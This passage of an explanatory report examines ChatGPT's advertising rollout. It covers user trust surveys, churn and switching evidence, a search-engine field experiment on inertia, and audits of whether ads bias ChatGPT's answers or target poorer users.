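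People may be less willing to spend real money. In the same survey, more than 80 percent said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed, and Zou found that knowing this predicted protective steps better than concern did. So some people may not act because they don't know their conversations could be used for training.

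A free user could tell Ipsos that advertisements would lower their trust and still prefer them to a monthly bill. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports that free ChatGPT users preferred an ad-funded version, while paying subscribers preferred a subscription.

### What OpenAI reported and what its user numbers leave out

On 26 March, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates. It gave no figures, didn't explain how it measured trust, and cited no outside check. If it surveyed only people who were still using ChatGPT, the results would miss anyone who had left because of the advertisements. Dismissal rates could also be low because users had learned to ignore the advertisements. Still, if the advertisements had caused widespread anger, more people would probably have dismissed them, and OpenAI's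 decision to expand suggests that it saw nothing alarming.

Meanwhile, ChatGPT kept growing. It had more than 800 million weekly users when the test began, according to Novyny.LIVE's *ChatGPT will have ads*, and 1.2 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. This growth doesn't show that few people minded the advertisements, because the totals don't show how many users left. A gain of about 400 million could mean that 400 million people joined and nobody left, or that 500 million joined and 100 million left.

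ChatGPT's growth slowed from more than 10 percent a month in February to an average of about 5 percent a month over the next eight months. This isn't evidence of a backlash, because any service this large eventually runs short of new people to reach.

The total also doesn't show when people leave only in part. Someone who dislikes the advertisements might take all their shopping questions to Claude but still ask ChatGPT for a recipe every Sunday. They would still count as a weekly user, even though they had punished OpenAI by taking away questions that attract advertisers.

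OpenAI could measure the effect of advertisements by randomly exempting some eligible users from them. After six months, it would compare how many people in each group still used ChatGPT, what they asked it and how many had cancelled or upgraded. If about 80 percent of users normally stay that long, OpenAI would need roughly 25,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in how many stay. It has hundreds of millions of users, so it could detect much smaller effects. Outsiders could only make a rougher comparison, such as following the same British users before and after August alongside similar people in a country without advertisements.

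Randomly exempting some users from advertisements would also separate the effect of the ads from other reasons people leave. Someone who cancels over a company's political donations or a military contract is punishing the company's conduct, not its answers. A raw count of cancellations could mistake that kind of boycott for a reaction to advertising. But the boycott would affect users with and without ads about equally, so it wouldn't distort the difference between the two groups.

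Anthropic tried to use ChatGPT's advertisements to persuade people to switch to Claude. Before the Super Bowl in February, it released commercials with titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. It is hard to establish whether people switched as a result. The number of app-store reviews of Claude jumped in March and April, but *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) points out that this coincided with major new features and changes to Claude's free limits. In the same collection of reviews, complaints about advertisements came mainly from users of Microsoft Copilot, some of whom rejected advertising in an assistant completely.

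The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* quotes a Reddit user who wrote "RIP ChatGPT." It is unclear from the comment whether the user stopped using ChatGPT.

### How little a departing free user costs OpenAI

Even if many free users did leave, OpenAI might not lose much. Dividing $1 billion a year in advertising revenue by 1.2 billion weekly users gives about 83 cents each. The average is higher for people who see advertisements, because the 1.2 billion includes subscribers who see none and users in countries where advertisements had only just started. But a Go subscriber pays $96 a year at the American price, as much as advertising brings in from about 115 average users. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses a little advertising income and the chance of a future subscription, but it saves the cost of answering them.

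In the condition for deterrence, L is therefore small for most people who see advertisements and much larger for subscribers to the more expensive plans, who see none. Complaints from subscribers also led OpenAI to withdraw the app suggestions in December. Whether or not OpenAI reasoned this way, it introduced advertising mostly to people who could do it the least financial harm. The Decoder cites an early 2025 estimate that only about 5 percent of users paid.

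Only leaving ChatGPT or using it less clearly punishes OpenAI for the advertisements. A free user who hates them can also remove them by upgrading to a more expensive plan, but OpenAI then earns more from that user than from one who tolerates the advertisements. Accepting fewer free messages leaves the user with less, and it probably saves OpenAI computing power.

### Why staying doesn't mean approving

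Leaving appears to be easy. Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant, though only about 43 percent regularly relied on different assistants for different tasks. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82 percent of respondents used at least two assistants, and concluded that switching costs were negligible. But they recruited largely through technology forums, and about 80 percent of their respondents used AI chat daily, so these people are much more likely than the average user to have an alternative at hand.

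In Awan and colleagues' data, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. This suggests that habit matters, although people who come from a competitor may also be harder to please. Zou also counts losing saved conversations, preferences and files as a drawback of switching, but doesn't estimate how large it is.

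Search engines provide better evidence on inertia. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with Americans who searched the web on desktop computers. When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, Microsoft Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33 percent of those who accepted preferred to keep it. MediaPost's *Would You Switch From Google To Bing For A Price* reports that the payment was $10 and that 58 percent of people switched for it. These figures imply that about 19 percent of the people offered the money ended up preferring Bing.

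The researchers also changed some people's default search engine from Google to Bing, and many never changed it back, which the researchers attribute to inattention. They write in ProMarket that Google does give better results, but that people overestimate how much better. Letting people choose freely did little to correct this belief because they chose based on what they already thought, whereas using Bing for two weeks gave them new information.

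Something similar may be true of assistants. Zou found that 41 percent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Using Claude may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. The payments in the search experiment help separate these explanations because they led people to try Bing who would not otherwise have done so.

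The search experiment shows that people can stay with a service because they aren't paying attention or misjudge the alternatives. A ChatGPT user who stayed after February may have accepted the advertisements, or may never have considered leaving. The experiment didn't test how people react to a fault, since nobody had made Google's results worse, but people can also keep using something they think is getting worse. In a survey of 1,008 American consumers reported in Chain Store Age's *Despite trust issues, consumer use of AI search grows*, seven in ten said they had used AI more for product searches over the past year, but the share who found it more helpful than ordinary search had fallen from 82 to 54 percent.

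### Did advertising change the answers?

Even a perfect experiment on who stayed and who left would measure only how people respond to advertisements they can see. It would not show whether they would notice a slanted recommendation, or how angry they would be if they found out. Someone might happily accept labelled advertisements because they believe the promise that the answers are independent of them.

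Auditors have to study the answers to find out whether OpenAI is keeping that promise. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, sent ChatGPT more than 50,000 commercial questions. According to Search Engine Land's *Study*, 26 percent of the questions produced an ad, always below the answer. The answer named the advertiser in 4.4 percent of cases and cited it as a source in 3.6 percent. The corresponding citation rate in Google's AI Mode was 11.5 percent, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

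Search Engine Land infers that buying an advertisement doesn't make ChatGPT much more likely to mention a brand. The low figures are reassuring, but establishing this would require knowing how often ChatGPT would have named the same companies if they had never advertised. If it would have named them in 2 percent of answers, then 4.4 percent would mean that advertising had more than doubled their mentions. Some of the low overlap may also come from poor matching, since about one advertisement in seven had nothing to do with the question. A count of names also wouldn't detect the kind of underselling that the bookshop assistants practised.

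OpenAI said in February that it would not show advertisements near health or politics, but SE Ranking found them on 28.7 percent of its healthcare questions and 28.8 percent of its questions about news and politics. OpenAI may define those topics more narrowly than SE Ranking does. One of the news questions, for example, was about newspaper subscriptions.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an August 2026 academic study in which Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues ran 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements, all clearly separate from the text of the answers. Accounts set up to resemble people in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds fell by about 2 percent for each additional $1,000 of neighbourhood income, which would cut them by more than half over a gap of $50,000. The researchers couldn't tell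 why. If real users see the same pattern, the people who get the most advertisements are also those least able to pay to avoid them.

Some marketing firms claim that the answers did change. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* analysed 206,412 answers about 43 brands and found shifts beginning in early December. But OpenAI changes its models for many reasons, and the firm had no comparison that could isolate the effect of advertising. Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* reports that ChatGPT's citations dipped to their lowest point three weeks after the advertisements started. OpenAI released a new model designed to cite less at the same time.

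A stronger audit would compare how ChatGPT describes several hundred brands before and after they start advertising, using brands that never advertise to account for changes in the model. A cooperating advertiser could strengthen the test by switching its campaigns on and off at random. Comparing free accounts that have turned advertisements off with ones that haven't would be easier, but it would miss any slant OpenAI had introduced into the model that serves both.

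The design of the advertisements has also changed, according to AdExchanger. They first appeared in a shaded box with an unmissable "sponsored" label at the top, but the latest version has no box and a less obvious label off to the side. OpenAI says people shouldn't have to guess what is an advertisement. But the encouraging results it reported in March came from an earlier period, and people who tolerated an obvious advertisement haven't necessarily agreed to one they might overlook. In September, Reuters reports, OpenAI also began testing agents sponsored by businesses. If a user asks one of these agents for advice, the answer itself may come from the sponsor, so a promise to keep advertisements below the answer would offer little protection.
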